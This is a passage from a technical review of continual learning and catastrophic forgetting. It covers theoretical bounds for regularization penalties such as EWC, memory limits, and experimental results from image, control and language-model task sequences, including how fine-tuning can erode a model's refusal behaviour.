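A bound on the average loss, like average accuracy, can hide the failure of a single task, such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose safety training is one of 100 tasks that each appear once. A limit of 10R²Δ²/k on the average allows the loss on one task to be as high as 10R²Δ², which is far above the maximum of 0.5. The model could therefore stop refusing harmful requests entirely without violating the bound. Longer sequences of one-off tasks don't help, because each task's share of the average shrinks as fast as the bound does.

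If the developer instead draws repeatedly from M tasks at random, the expected loss on any one of them after k updates is at most M times the average bound, or 1.5M/(k + 1) × R²Δ². With ten tasks and 100 updates, that is about 0.15R²Δ², less than a third of the maximum. To get this guarantee for refusals, the developer has to keep the safety examples and include them among the tasks to draw from, rather than train on them once at the beginning.

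The bounds also cover only the tasks' training examples. A model can end with a small loss on every task while its weights are far from θ*, because directions that the data barely constrain contribute little to the loss. Its behaviour on inputs unlike any of the training data may have changed. The theorems limit the change from the starting model only through Δ, and measuring Δ requires finding weights that solve every task, including the ones that haven't arrived yet.

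### From linear models to deep networks

Levinstein and colleagues justify the linear setting partly by pointing to extremely wide neural networks, whose weights move so little during training that the outputs change almost linearly with them. A large language model might behave similarly in a short fine-tuning run, but over hundreds of updates its weights may move too far for the approximation to hold.

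*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the geometric analysis to deep classifiers. It studies homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. As in the linear case, the model solves each task completely before moving on, and tasks arrive in a cycle or at random. Forgetting is the largest amount by which the model falls short of a required confidence margin on any training example from an earlier task.

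In a deep network, the weights that solve a task generally form a curved set instead of a flat one. The solution to the new task nearest the old weights can then be farther from θ* than the old weights were, and the Pythagorean argument no longer applies.

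## Bounds on forgetting when tasks conflict, data are noisy or memory is limited

The proofs for linear models assume that some point θ* solves every task, and they rely on each update bringing the weights closer to it. If two datasets contain different answers to the same question, no such point exists.

### Two tasks that contradict each other

Suppose task A teaches a model to refuse questions about drug doses and task B teaches it to answer them. In a model with one weight, let the losses be ½(θ − 1)² for A and ½(θ + 1)² for B. The developer alternates between the tasks with a moving anchor and a fixed penalty strength λ. The weight settles into a cycle, ending at +x after every update on A and at −x after every update on B. Putting these values into the update formula gives x = (1 − λx)/(1 + λ), so

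x = 1/(1 + 2λ)

| λ | Weight after A and after B | Loss on the task just learned | Loss on the other task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 9 | ±0.053 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.501 |
| 99 | ±0.005 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.500 |

Without a penalty, each update completely undoes the last one. A stronger penalty narrows the cycle around the best compromise, θ = 0, but the weight takes longer to get there. With λ = 99, a weight that starts at 1, where it solves task A, is still at about 0.6 after 50 updates.

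No schedule for λ can achieve a lower total loss than the compromise, because the two losses add up to θ² + 1, which is at least 1. Raising λ by 1 with each update, as EWC's stiffness does for tasks of equal curvature, makes the weight the average of all the optima so far. The cycle then shrinks toward zero, and both losses approach 0.5.

The compromise also depends on how often each task appears. If one update in 50 trains on A and the rest train on B, the best compromise is −0.96. With λ = 9, each update on A moves the weight from −1.00 to −0.80, and the next 49 updates move it back. So a developer who retrains refusals once every 50 updates would regain little if the other 49 datasets trained the opposite behavior.

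### Bounds for tasks in a fixed cycle

Cai and Diakonikolas (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning*, bounded forgetting without assuming that the tasks share a solution. They studied convex losses with a moving anchor and tasks that repeat in the same order. Since the lowest possible average loss may be above zero, they bounded how far the average loss exceeds that minimum.

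For losses whose slope changes gradually, the bound has two parts. The first comes from conflict between tasks, measured by how steep each task's loss is at the best compromise. If the tasks share a solution, these slopes are all zero, and so is this part. Otherwise it is proportional to 1/λ², as in the two-task example, where the excess is about 1/(8λ²) for large λ. The second part comes from the distance the weights still have to travel. It is proportional to λ and shrinks as the number of passes grows.

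The excess falls roughly as the number of passes to the power −2/3 when λ balances the two parts. Cai and Diakonikolas point out that increasing the penalty beyond a critical strength worsens both the bound on forgetting and the fit to the current task.

The rate is slower if we assume only that the losses have slope at most G. After K passes, the excess is at most GD(1 + ½ ln K)/√K, where D is the starting distance from the best compromise. This bound is about a third of GD after 100 passes, or 1,000 updates with ten tasks.

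As when the tasks share a solution, the proof for smooth losses requires a λ that grows with the number of tasks in the cycle. The 2025 version, *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting*, adds a lower bound showing that a large penalty is necessary to limit forgetting.

### Noise can cause forgetting by itself

Tasks that share the same true weights can still interfere if their labels contain random errors. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023) analysed two such regression tasks in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*. The model fits the first task without a penalty, then fits the second with a penalty for moving away from the first solution.

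Suppose each task has 1,000 examples and the noise has a variance of 1. In one direction, the first task's data have a curvature of 1, so the weight estimated from them has an error variance of 1/1,000. The second task's data hardly vary in that direction and have a curvature of only 0.001, so the weight estimated from them alone has an error variance of 1/(1,000 × 0.001) = 1. Unpenalized training on the second task replaces the first estimate with the second, which raises the mean squared error on the first task by about 1, as much as the noise variance.

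With λ = 0.01, the model keeps 91% of the old estimate in that direction, and the rise is only 0.008. However, the penalty hinders learning in directions that only the second task constrains. If the true weight in such a direction is 1, the starting weight is 0 and the curvature is 0.01, the update closes half the gap and leaves an error of 0.0025 on the second task. Li, Wu and Braverman proved that the total excess error is exactly the sum of forgetting and intransigence, the failure to learn, and that λ controls the trade-off between them.

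They also constructed a pair of tasks for which no λ works. The second task has a curvature of 0.001 in two directions. The first task has a curvature of 1 in one of them, where the old estimate is very accurate, and a millionth in the other, where it is nearly worthless. A uniform penalty keeps the same share, ρ, of the old estimate in both directions. The error is then about (1 − ρ)² on the first task and about ρ² on the second, so the total is never below one half. Training on both datasets together gives a total of 0.002.

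A penalty that varies by direction solves this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derived the best one for any number of noisy regression tasks with the same true weights. Before update t, the penalty matrix is

(n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂ + … + n_(t−1)Σ_(t−1)) / n_t

plus a small term that depends on the noise and the starting weights. Here n is a task's number of examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix of its inputs, which for regression is also the curvature of its loss. In the example that defeats a uniform penalty, this matrix has strengths of 1 and one millionth. The update moves the weights 0.1% of the way in the direction the first task had settled and 99.9% in the other.

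When all tasks have the same number of examples, the formula is online EWC without decay. Its error is nearly the same as that of training on all the data at once, falls with every informative task, and does not depend on task order. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, without a penalty, more earlier tasks cannot reduce the error below a fixed floor if each task has fewer examples than the model has weights.

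In a simulation of 20 tasks with 150 examples each and a model with 200 weights, the error stayed nearly constant when training had no penalty. A uniform penalty steadily reduced the error when all tasks had similar inputs but barely reduced it when the input distributions differed. A penalty using the accumulated matrix approached the error of joint training in both cases.

### What the commuting assumption removes

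Both analyses of noise assume that the tasks' covariance matrices commute, so multiplying any two gives the same result in either order. Every task then has the same axes of curvature, and tasks differ only in how much curvature they have along each one.

In the earlier model with two weights and one example per task, the covariances commute only if the tasks are identical or at right angles, the two cases in which unpenalized training causes no forgetting. Levinstein and colleagues point out more generally that assuming commuting covariances removes the interference between misaligned tasks and leaves noise as the only cause of damage. The proof that Zhao and colleagues' formula is best therefore covers only cases without that interference.

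Without the assumption, Zhao and colleagues proved that some choice of penalty keeps the error from rising from one task to the next, but they gave no formula for it. The method also worked in their simulations, where the random inputs did not commute exactly.

### A penalty strength for a known number of tasks

*Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) studies a uniform penalty when labels are noisy and each task's optimum is drawn independently at random around a common centre. The best fixed λ then grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks T, as T/ln T. If there is no noise and all tasks share one optimum, the best λ is zero.

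The one-weight model shows why. Suppose the weight starts at a distance of 1 from the centre, the optima scatter around the centre with standard deviation 1, and every task has curvature 1. With ρ = λ/(1 + λ), the expected squared distance from the centre after T updates is

ρ^(2T) + (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) × (1 − ρ^(2T))

The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and the second is the scatter that recent tasks leave in the weight.

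| Number of tasks | Best fixed λ | Squared distance at the best λ | Squared distance with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 0.0023 | 0.091 |

Karpel and colleagues proved that when tasks have different optima, the average loss over all tasks seen eventually rises with each further task under any fixed λ. This happens because the weights are always biased toward the latest few tasks, which make up a shrinking share of the total. With a λ tuned for ten tasks, the average loss stops improving soon after the tenth.

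Karpel and colleagues tested the rule on 500 images of handwritten digits, with a fifth of the training labels flipped at random. The best λ grew roughly as T/ln T for both a linear model and a small neural network, but the formula did not predict its exact value. They suggest tuning λ on ten tasks and multiplying it by 100 for 1,000 tasks, which ignores the logarithm. In the one-weight example, that would give λ = 500 and a squared distance of 0.019, eight times what the best λ gives. A developer also has to know T in advance, but a deployed model has no planned last update.

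Early stopping follows the same pattern. Karpel and Soudry (2026) found in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* that when the optima are independent draws, the best fixed step size shrinks as ln T/T, where T is the number of tasks. They also found a regime in which the best step size does not shrink to zero as T grows.

Stiffening can do harm when the optimum moves steadily. If the optimum of a one-weight model with curvature 1 moves by v between updates, the weight trails it by λv in the long run, so at λ = 240 the model is 240 updates behind.

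Raising λ can also harm classification. Levinstein and colleagues cite a 2023 example by Evron and colleagues in which a linear classifier learns tasks under very weak penalties that grow at a doubly exponential rate (such as 10⁻²⁸, 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻⁷), which harms convergence. With the usual classification losses, a weakly penalized update scales the weights roughly by ln(1/λ), so each step in that sequence halves the target scale for the new task and gives the old weights relatively more influence. The example is not evidence against moderate schedules, such as Levinstein and colleagues' rising schedule for regression, which grows only about fiftyfold over 100 updates.

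### How much a model has to remember

For linear tasks with a shared solution θ*, a developer can prevent forgetting entirely by storing the full Fisher matrix, which records every direction that past examples constrain. The old weights and θ* both solve the old tasks, so they differ only in the unconstrained directions, and an update can solve the new task by moving only in those. According to Levinstein and colleagues, this requires storing up to about d² numbers for d weights. When tasks conflict, the same matrix only leads to the compromise that joint training would find.

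If the old tasks constrain few directions, the developer can store just those. Fifty tasks of 1,000 examples each constrain at most 50,000 directions, but each direction has one number per weight, so storing 50,000 of them for a model with a billion weights takes 5 × 10¹³ numbers. If the examples were texts of 1,000 tokens, storing the texts instead would take 50 million tokens, about a millionth as many numbers.

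Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, asked whether any method could get by with much less. Their learner sees k tasks once each and must end with at most an error rate ε on every one. Each example takes b bits, and v measures how rich the set of possible rules is (its VC dimension). They proved that for some sets of rules, any learner needs memory proportional to

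k × v × b / ε

even if a single rule fits all the tasks. Learning one task takes roughly v/ε examples, so the bound is about the cost of storing enough examples of every task. In the worst case, no compression does substantially better.

The proof turns learning into a message-passing problem for three people. In the simplest version, Alice holds one secret number labelled 1, and Bob holds half of all the other possible numbers, labelled 0. Charlie receives one number and must name its label. Either Alice has told Bob something useful about her number, or Bob has to send Charlie a message long enough to describe his whole set.

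Chen and colleagues then give Alice k tasks with v secrets each. Bob's data cover only one of those tasks, and Charlie's question concerns one secret in it. Alice doesn't know which secret will matter, so a message much shorter than k × v bits carries almost no information about it. The messages stand for the learner's memory, which must therefore be large at one stage or the other. Charlie is essential because Bob could answer from his own data without remembering anything. A harder version of the puzzle, in which the secrets are lines in a grid, adds the factor b.

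A model's weights are a memory of fixed size. Seven billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 14 gigabytes. If every update added 10 megabytes of unrelated information that later updates had to preserve, the weights would be full after 1,400 updates, which is less than a year at Cursor's update rate. Real updates share much of their content, so they may need far less space.

Going through the tasks more than once reduces the memory needed. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs the memory for a single task multiplied by about (k/ε)^(2/c), apart from smaller factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, this multiplier is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight, compared with 10,000 for a single pass. The algorithm trains a series of rules that vote on each example, and later passes give more weight to the examples that their combined vote misclassifies.

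### Which case fits a deployed model

Repeated fine-tuning probably mixes these cases. A large model has room for both tax law and a programming library, so a shared solution is plausible for most added knowledge. Conflict is more likely when datasets apply different standards to the same requests, for example when one rewards frankness and another rewards agreement. Evron and colleagues note that forgetting can be useful when a new task contradicts an old one, as it would be after a change in tax rates. Human preference labels are also noisy, and updates that follow users' requests are unlikely to be random draws from a fixed set.

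A developer who keeps the datasets can estimate how much they conflict by training one copy of the original model on all of them together and a separate copy on each. If the copies train for long enough, the conflict on each dataset is roughly how much worse the joint copy does on it than the separate copy. To estimate the noise, the developer can have a second group of people label a sample of the examples. Comparing the separate copies also shows whether the target is moving. If the copies for updates 1 and 20 behave less alike than those for updates 1 and 2, a penalty that keeps getting stronger will keep the model from following the target.

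The same comparison can show why a model refuses fewer harmful requests, if the joint training includes the original safety data. If the jointly trained copy still refuses them and the sequentially trained model doesn't, the order of training or the penalty caused the loss, and replaying safety examples could repair it. If the joint copy also refuses less, the new data conflict with the safety data. No penalty strength can then satisfy both, so the developer has to change the data or give the safety examples more weight.

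## Long task sequences in image classification and control

Small networks that classify images or control simulated robots take little compute to train, which makes them useful for studying what a penalty does over many updates, but most published sequences are still short. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, note that most work on continual reinforcement learning uses 3 to 10 tasks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds a penalty for every earlier task and reports no difficulty in scaling EWC, but its sequences have at most 15 tasks.

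### Twenty control tasks

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, and then on the same ten again. The network had four layers of 256 units and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. The researchers specified which head to use at test time, a condition known as task identity.

The methods compared were a uniform penalty (L2), EWC, memory-aware synapses (MAS) and PackNet. MAS rates a weight's importance by how much changing it alters the network's outputs. PackNet assigns a share of the weights to each task and then freezes them, and it requires the number of tasks in advance.

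Tomilin and colleagues used a cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup, with a new kitchen layout for each task. Their network had two layers of 128 units and separate heads. A score of 1 means the agents delivered as much soup as one agent could deliver alone with perfect play.

Forward transfer compares how quickly the network learns each task with how quickly a new network does. It is zero if they learn equally fast and negative if the continually trained network is slower.

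| Method | Robot arm, final success rate | Robot arm, forward transfer | Cooking game, final score | Cooking game, forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.32 |
| L2 | 0.43 | −0.71 | – | – |
| MAS | 0.51 | −0.52 | 1.28 | −0.49 |
| EWC | 0.60 | −0.17 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Online EWC | – | – | 1.61 | −0.21 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.75 | −0.05 |

The cooking scores are for the easiest kitchens. Fine-tuning without a penalty lost nearly all performance on earlier tasks, while every penalty in the table kept average forgetting at or below 0.03. The penalized networks scored lower than PackNet because they had learned less to begin with.

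### From 10 tasks to 100

The cooking game also allows a direct test of sequence length, because a program can generate any number of kitchens. The table gives the average score over all tasks at the end of training.

| Number of tasks | EWC, average | EWC, sum over tasks | Online EWC, average | Online EWC, sum over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 16 | 1.55 | 16 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.61 | 32 |
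| 100 | 0.23 | 23 | 1.45 | 145 |

EWC's total score rose by less than half when the number of tasks increased tenfold. A network would get the same final score of 0.23 if it learned about 14 kitchens as well as in the short sequence and none of the other 86. On somewhat harder kitchens, EWC stopped improving after about 20 tasks, while online EWC improved throughout.

Tomilin and colleagues list a single penalty strength for EWC and a decay factor of 0.9 for online EWC. In the one-weight model, the two methods behave similarly at first. Suppose each task adds a tenth of its own curvature to the stiffness. The tenth update then closes 53% of the gap to the new task's optimum with EWC and 64% with online EWC. The hundredth update closes 9% with EWC and 53% with online EWC, because the decay limits how much the stiffness can grow.

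Online EWC's good retention is more surprising. With a decay factor of 0.9, a task from 50 updates ago keeps only 0.5% of its original contribution to the penalty, yet the average score stayed high. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that in small kitchens the same features work for many tasks. Training on later kitchens would then keep protecting the weights that earlier ones need.

### Known and unknown task identity

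Penalties looked very effective in early tests on images. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that errors grew only modestly as a network trained with EWC learned a series of shuffled-digit tasks. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced SI, a penalty that estimates each weight's importance during training from how much its changes reduced the loss. A network trained with SI kept high accuracy on its first shuffled-digit task while learning nine more.

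These results depend heavily on what the network has to predict at test time. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) tested the same penalties on three versions of shuffled digits, tuning the penalty strength separately for each. In the first, the network is told which task an image comes from. In the second, it is not told, but all tasks share the same ten outputs, so it only has to identify the digit. In the third, every digit of every task is a separate class, and the network has to choose among all of them.

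| Method | Task known | Task unknown, shared outputs | All classes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 95.4% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Online EWC | 95.2% | 92.5% | 42.6% |
| SI | 96.3% | 93.9% | 58.5% |
| MAS | 96.7% | 94.1% | 50.8% |

The collapse in the last column occurs because the network has to choose among the classes of all tasks. Suppose that a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then cars from trucks. On a photograph of a cat, it scores cat 5, dog 1, car 7 and truck 1. If the choice is limited to the first task's classes, cat and dog, it gives "cat" a probability of 98%. If it has to choose among all four, it gives "cat" 12% and answers "car".

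The second update's data contain no cats, so a high car score on cat photographs adds nothing to the loss. The penalty doesn't prevent such scores either, because the weights leading to the car output played no part in the first task and have little or no stored importance. Maltoni and Lomonaco point out this flaw in SI, which treats a weight that never moved as unimportant even if raising it would ruin the old classification. A stronger penalty on the shared layers would still not train the network to distinguish cats from cars.

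On six tasks made from two collections of small photographs, Maltoni and Lomonaco found that average accuracy was more than 30 points lower when the network had to choose among all classes instead of only those in one task. This held for every method they tested both ways. Their own method trains new output weights from zero for each batch of new classes, subtracts their average and stores them, and it applies an SI penalty only to the shared layers. On 50 objects in nine batches, it reached about 70% accuracy, higher than EWC, SI or any other penalty alone. The same network reached 91.3% when trained on all the data at once.

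Telling a network which task it is doing is not enough by itself. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate heads, scores in the cooking game fell to about a third, but removing the input that identified the task made almost no difference. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes using the task identity to switch off some hidden units, which separates tasks inside the network. On shuffled digits, this method did poorly alone but beat the others when combined with SI. Switching units off reduces the overlap between tasks, and SI's penalty protects the weights that tasks still share.

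A language model most closely resembles the setting in the middle column. It has the same outputs (its vocabulary) for every task and must infer from the prompt what the user wants.

### One hundred classes in up to 100 tasks

Recent image work on long sequences mostly uses the hardest version, in which the network isn't told which task an image belongs to and no earlier examples are stored. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026) divided 100 classes of small photographs into 10, 20, 50 or 100 tasks. The networks were ResNet-18s, a standard type, and started untrained. The table gives accuracy over all 100 classes after the last task, where guessing would give 1%.

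| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC++ | 52.7% | 42.1% | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| AdaGauss | 46.6% | 40.8% | 15.6% | 6.9% |
| ACIL | 40.7% | 33.2% | 25.0% | 14.0% |

EFC++ and AdaGauss keep training the whole network, limit its changes with a regularization term, and correct their stored summaries of old classes as the network's features shift. Errors in these corrections accumulate. ACIL trains the network on the first task, then freezes it and updates only the output layer. It therefore depends on features learned from the first task, which gets smaller as the sequence gets longer.

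The tasks in the table get smaller as the sequence gets longer, because the total amount of data stays the same. At 100 tasks, each update contains a single class, so the network has no other class to compare it with. Some of the decline must come from the smaller tasks, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of sequence length.

Jučas and Pan's own method, CIRCLE, avoids both problems by never training the features. It passes each image through a fixed random network and fits only the output layer, using a formula. The formula uses the number of images in each class, the sum of their features and one matrix of feature products. These are running totals, so the order of the data and the number of tasks don't matter. The final accuracy, above 42%, is the same for 10 tasks as for 100. It beats every trained network from 20 tasks on, but not EFC++ at 10. CIRCLE prevents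 forgetting for the same reason a full curvature matrix does in linear regression. The trained part of the model is linear, and the totals contain everything the formula uses.

### Tuning on a short sequence

A penalty strength that works for ten tasks can be wrong for a hundred. It tends to be too strong if the penalty accumulates, like EWC's, as happened in the cooking game, and too weak if the penalty's strength stays constant, because the best fixed λ grows with the number of tasks.

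Maltoni and Lomonaco demonstrated the second problem with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the new images. λ is the share of the training loss given to this penalty. With λ = 0.5 throughout, the network retained old classes well at first but forgot too much in later batches. With λ = 0.8, it barely learned the classes in batches 2 to 6. They got good results by setting λ according to the proportion of old examples, which rose from 2/3 in the second batch to 9/10 in the ninth. Schwarz and colleagues likewise found that LwF retained the first of 50 alphabets very well for up to five tasks and then struggled.

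Tuning for the full sequence length helps, but doesn't remove the decline. Jučas and Pan retuned every method for each number of tasks, and accuracy still fell. Schwarz and colleagues chose their settings for the best average after five passes through all 50 alphabets. After one pass, online EWC reached 70.0%, compared with 26.2% for plain fine-tuning and 88.3% for a separate network per alphabet.

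Tuning of this kind also requires running the whole sequence several times. A developer whose model is at update 10 doesn't have the data for updates 11 to 100, so they can only rehearse on substitute data. The substitute sequence should be as long as the planned one, even if that means using a smaller model, because a short sequence may not show differences between methods. In the cooking game, EWC and online EWC give nearly identical results at ten tasks.

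### Network design and pretraining

Maltoni and Lomonaco trained two networks on their nine batches, both with convolutional layers pretrained on a large image collection. With EWC, the larger-capacity GoogLeNet kept improving, while the older CaffeNet levelled off after five or six batches. GoogLeNet also did better when trained on all the data at once, reaching 91.3% against CaffeNet's 74.1%, but the gap between the two networks was wider under EWC than under LwF.

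They blame CaffeNet's fully connected layers, which sit just before the output and matter to every task. Removing two of these layers made the network smaller and weaker, yet EWC's accuracy rose by a few points. Capacity therefore depends on which weights the tasks share as well as on how many there are. The experiment changes depth and layer type together, so it doesn't show the effect of width alone.

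Pretraining has a clearer effect, because a network with good general features needs to change less. On both of Maltoni and Lomonaco's networks, freezing all the shared layers after the first batch and training only the output weights worked better than EWC. The same strategy did badly in Jučas and Pan's long sequences, where the frozen network had learned from only a few classes.

A large first task may give some of the same benefit. Liu and Chang tested their corrected EWC, which reverses the scores when computing importance, on 100 classes with a large first task. Its accuracy averaged over the sequence fell from 63.8% with five tasks to 53.5% with 20, while that of ordinary EWC fell from 32.8% to 19.6%. A method that stored 20 images per old class reached 50.5% with 20 tasks, slightly less than the corrected EWC. These figures come from a single random seed, and accuracy averaged over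 the sequence is usually higher than accuracy after the last task.

### Loss of plasticity without a penalty

Networks trained without a regularization penalty can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), partly with Continual ImageNet, a long series of tasks that each involve distinguishing two classes of photograph. Over thousands of tasks, networks did worse on late tasks than on early ones, although the late tasks were no harder.

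Later work uses other tasks of equal difficulty for the same purpose. In one test in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026), a network memorizes random labels for the same 1,200 digit images in each of 50 tasks, with new labels each time. Because the tasks are equally hard and none helps with the next, a drop in how well the network fits the labels suggests that the cause is in the network.

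Tomilin and colleagues tested for the effect by training agents without a penalty on a sequence of ten kitchens, repeated ten times. On repeats, the agents' reward while learning a task averaged 20% lower than the first time, and their final reward was 11% lower. The share of inactive units rose from 41% to 51%. Most of the decline in learning had appeared after three repetitions. The researchers suspect that separate heads kept the decline smaller than in earlier studies.

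With EWC, the average score on the 100-task sequence was 86% lower than on the ten-task sequence. The 100 updates without a penalty reduced learning by far less. Online EWC used the same kind of network on 100 tasks and lost only 6%. Most of EWC's decline must therefore come from the growing penalty.

Forward transfer allows a similar comparison within shorter sequences. In the robot tasks, a fine-tuned network learned faster than a new one, while every penalty slowed learning, so the penalties caused the slowdown. Schwarz and colleagues found the same in Atari games. After five earlier games, a fine-tuned network scored 98% as high on the next game as a network trained on that game alone, while one trained with EWC scored 54% as high. With EWC, the score was already 55% after one earlier game, so the penalty restricted learning from the start, and the restriction didn't get noticeably worse.

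In the cooking game, fine-tuning without a penalty learned more slowly than a new network, with a forward transfer of −0.32. EWC's forward transfer was −0.58, so the penalty explains only part of its slowdown. Online EWC learned faster than fine-tuning, with a forward transfer of −0.21. A moderate penalty can help learning when it preserves features that later tasks reuse.

A cleaner test would start from one checkpoint late in a penalized sequence and compare three networks on the next task: a copy trained with the penalty, a copy trained without it, and a new network. The gap between the two copies measures stiffness. The gap between the unpenalized copy and the new network measures lost plasticity, though it also includes any useful knowledge the copy carries over. These papers compare separate runs, which mixes the two effects, because by task 20 a penalized network and one fine-tuned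 without the penalty have very different weights.

Poor results that look like lost plasticity can have other causes. On the second pass through the robot tasks, forward transfer fell for every method, and for fine-tuning it went from 0.32 to 0.08. Wołczyk and colleagues list loss of plasticity as one possible reason. They also found that emptying the store of recent experience at each task change hurts, because the robot then begins with random movements and learns from poor examples. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tested remedies for lost plasticity in a continually changing version of the game Agar.io. The remedies tended to raise average performance, with large variation between runs, but the paper suggests that the main obstacles may be exploration and working out which actions led to distant rewards.

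Networks may need more stability when tasks change gradually. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) slowly varied the body mass of simulated walking robots. EWC and a method that keeps several copies of the weights, each changing at a different speed, did better than methods that restore plasticity by resetting units or the last layer. Chua and colleagues conclude that instability caused most of the decline in performance. Their main experiments vary the mass along a noisy wave, so similar conditions return and old knowledge becomes useful again. Stability would help less if the mass changed steadily in one direction.

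### Gradual, sudden and levelling decline

The shape of a decline depends partly on which average the researchers plot. Suppose a network scores 1.6 on each of its first 14 tasks, keeps those scores, and learns nothing more. Its average over all 100 planned tasks rises to 0.22 and stays there, which looks like a plateau. Its average over the tasks seen so far falls from 1.6 after 14 tasks to 0.45 after 50 and 0.22 after 100, which looks like a gradual decline. EWC's results in the cooking game follow this pattern, since the network kept its early tasks and stopped learning new ones.

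Maltoni and Lomonaco tested LwF, EWC and SI on all 100 classes from the start and found that accuracy levelled off after six or seven of ten training batches. They prefer this fixed test set because a test set that grows with the classes gets harder over time, which hid the plateau.

Online EWC declines the least in these experiments, with a small loss in performance over 100 kitchens. The class-incremental methods of Jučas and Pan decline more steeply as the number of tasks grows, but each of their figures comes from a separate run, so the figures don't measure decline within a single sequence.

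Networks fine-tuned without a penalty forget suddenly. In Maltoni and Lomonaco's nine-batch experiment, the network recognized 17% to 20% of all objects after the first batch, which contained 20% of them. After the second batch, it recognized about 10%, roughly the share of objects in that batch alone.

A penalized network can also fail abruptly once it has little capacity left. In one of their EWC runs on CaffeNet, the last batch involved too much training for the remaining capacity, and the network began to assign images of many different objects to one or a few classes. Average accuracy couldn't show whether the cause was poor learning or forgetting, so after every batch they checked which classes the network confused.

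## Long task sequences in language models

Researchers have put language models through long sequences of updates by training them to memorize batches of answers, training them on successive months of web text, and making thousands of edits to individual facts.

### One hundred sets of answers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. They never returned to an old set, and at test time they gave the model no hint about which set a question came from. They tested it on the same questions used in training, so the scores measure memory and not the ability to handle rephrased questions.

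The experiment was repeated on three datasets. The first pairs random six-character keys with random four-character values, so the model's prior knowledge can't help. The second contains facts about invented entities, written by another language model. The third has 5,000 real questions that the base model failed to answer in five attempts. Each task has 100 items in the first two datasets and 50 in the third.

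Instead of adjusting all the weights, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it:

W₀ + ρBA

Here A and B are thin matrices, and ρ is a fixed scale. The rank, 32 in these experiments, is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. For a frozen 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, A and B together have 128,000 entries, compared with 4 million in the frozen matrix. The correction can change the matrix in at most 32 independent directions.

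With shared LoRA, the developer keeps training the same A and B on every task, so the total change spans at most 32 directions, which each new task has to share with the earlier ones. With merged LoRA, the developer adds the finished correction to the frozen matrix after each task and starts a new pair, with B at zero so that it doesn't change the model's outputs before training. After 100 tasks, the merged corrections can span up to 3,200 directions, if the matrix has that many.

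### Three anchors that all move

Zhang and colleagues combined these two schemes with three kinds of penalty, which they call anchors. The function anchor penalizes differences between the new model's predictions and the previous model's on the current task's inputs. The weight anchor penalizes changes to important entries of A and B, using either online EWC without decay or synaptic intelligence (SI).

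The data anchor penalizes changes in the model's predictions on old material without storing any of it. Before each task, the previous model generates 300 sequences, each starting from the special symbol that precedes every training example. The new model is then trained to match the previous model's predictions on these sequences. By the last task, 300 sequences can cover at most about 3% of the 9,900 older items in the first two datasets.

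All three anchors are based on the model as it was after the previous task, so the next update also protects any wrong answers the model has picked up. The table gives the share of all answers that the model still got right after the 100th task, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, shared LoRA | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
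| Weight anchor only (SI) | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Weight anchor only (online EWC) | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Function anchor only | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Data anchor only | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Merged LoRA only | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Data anchor and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| All three anchors (with SI) and merged LoRA | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

Averaged over the datasets, plain fine-tuning retained 1.2%, the best single method 8.1%, and all three anchors with merged LoRA 34.9%. Zhang and colleagues call the last combination their best because it was the only one among the top three on every dataset. Leaving out the function anchor gives a higher average of 37.2% (15.7%, 41.2% and 54.8% on the three datasets), but the difference is well within the variation between seeds, which reached 10 points on the real questions.

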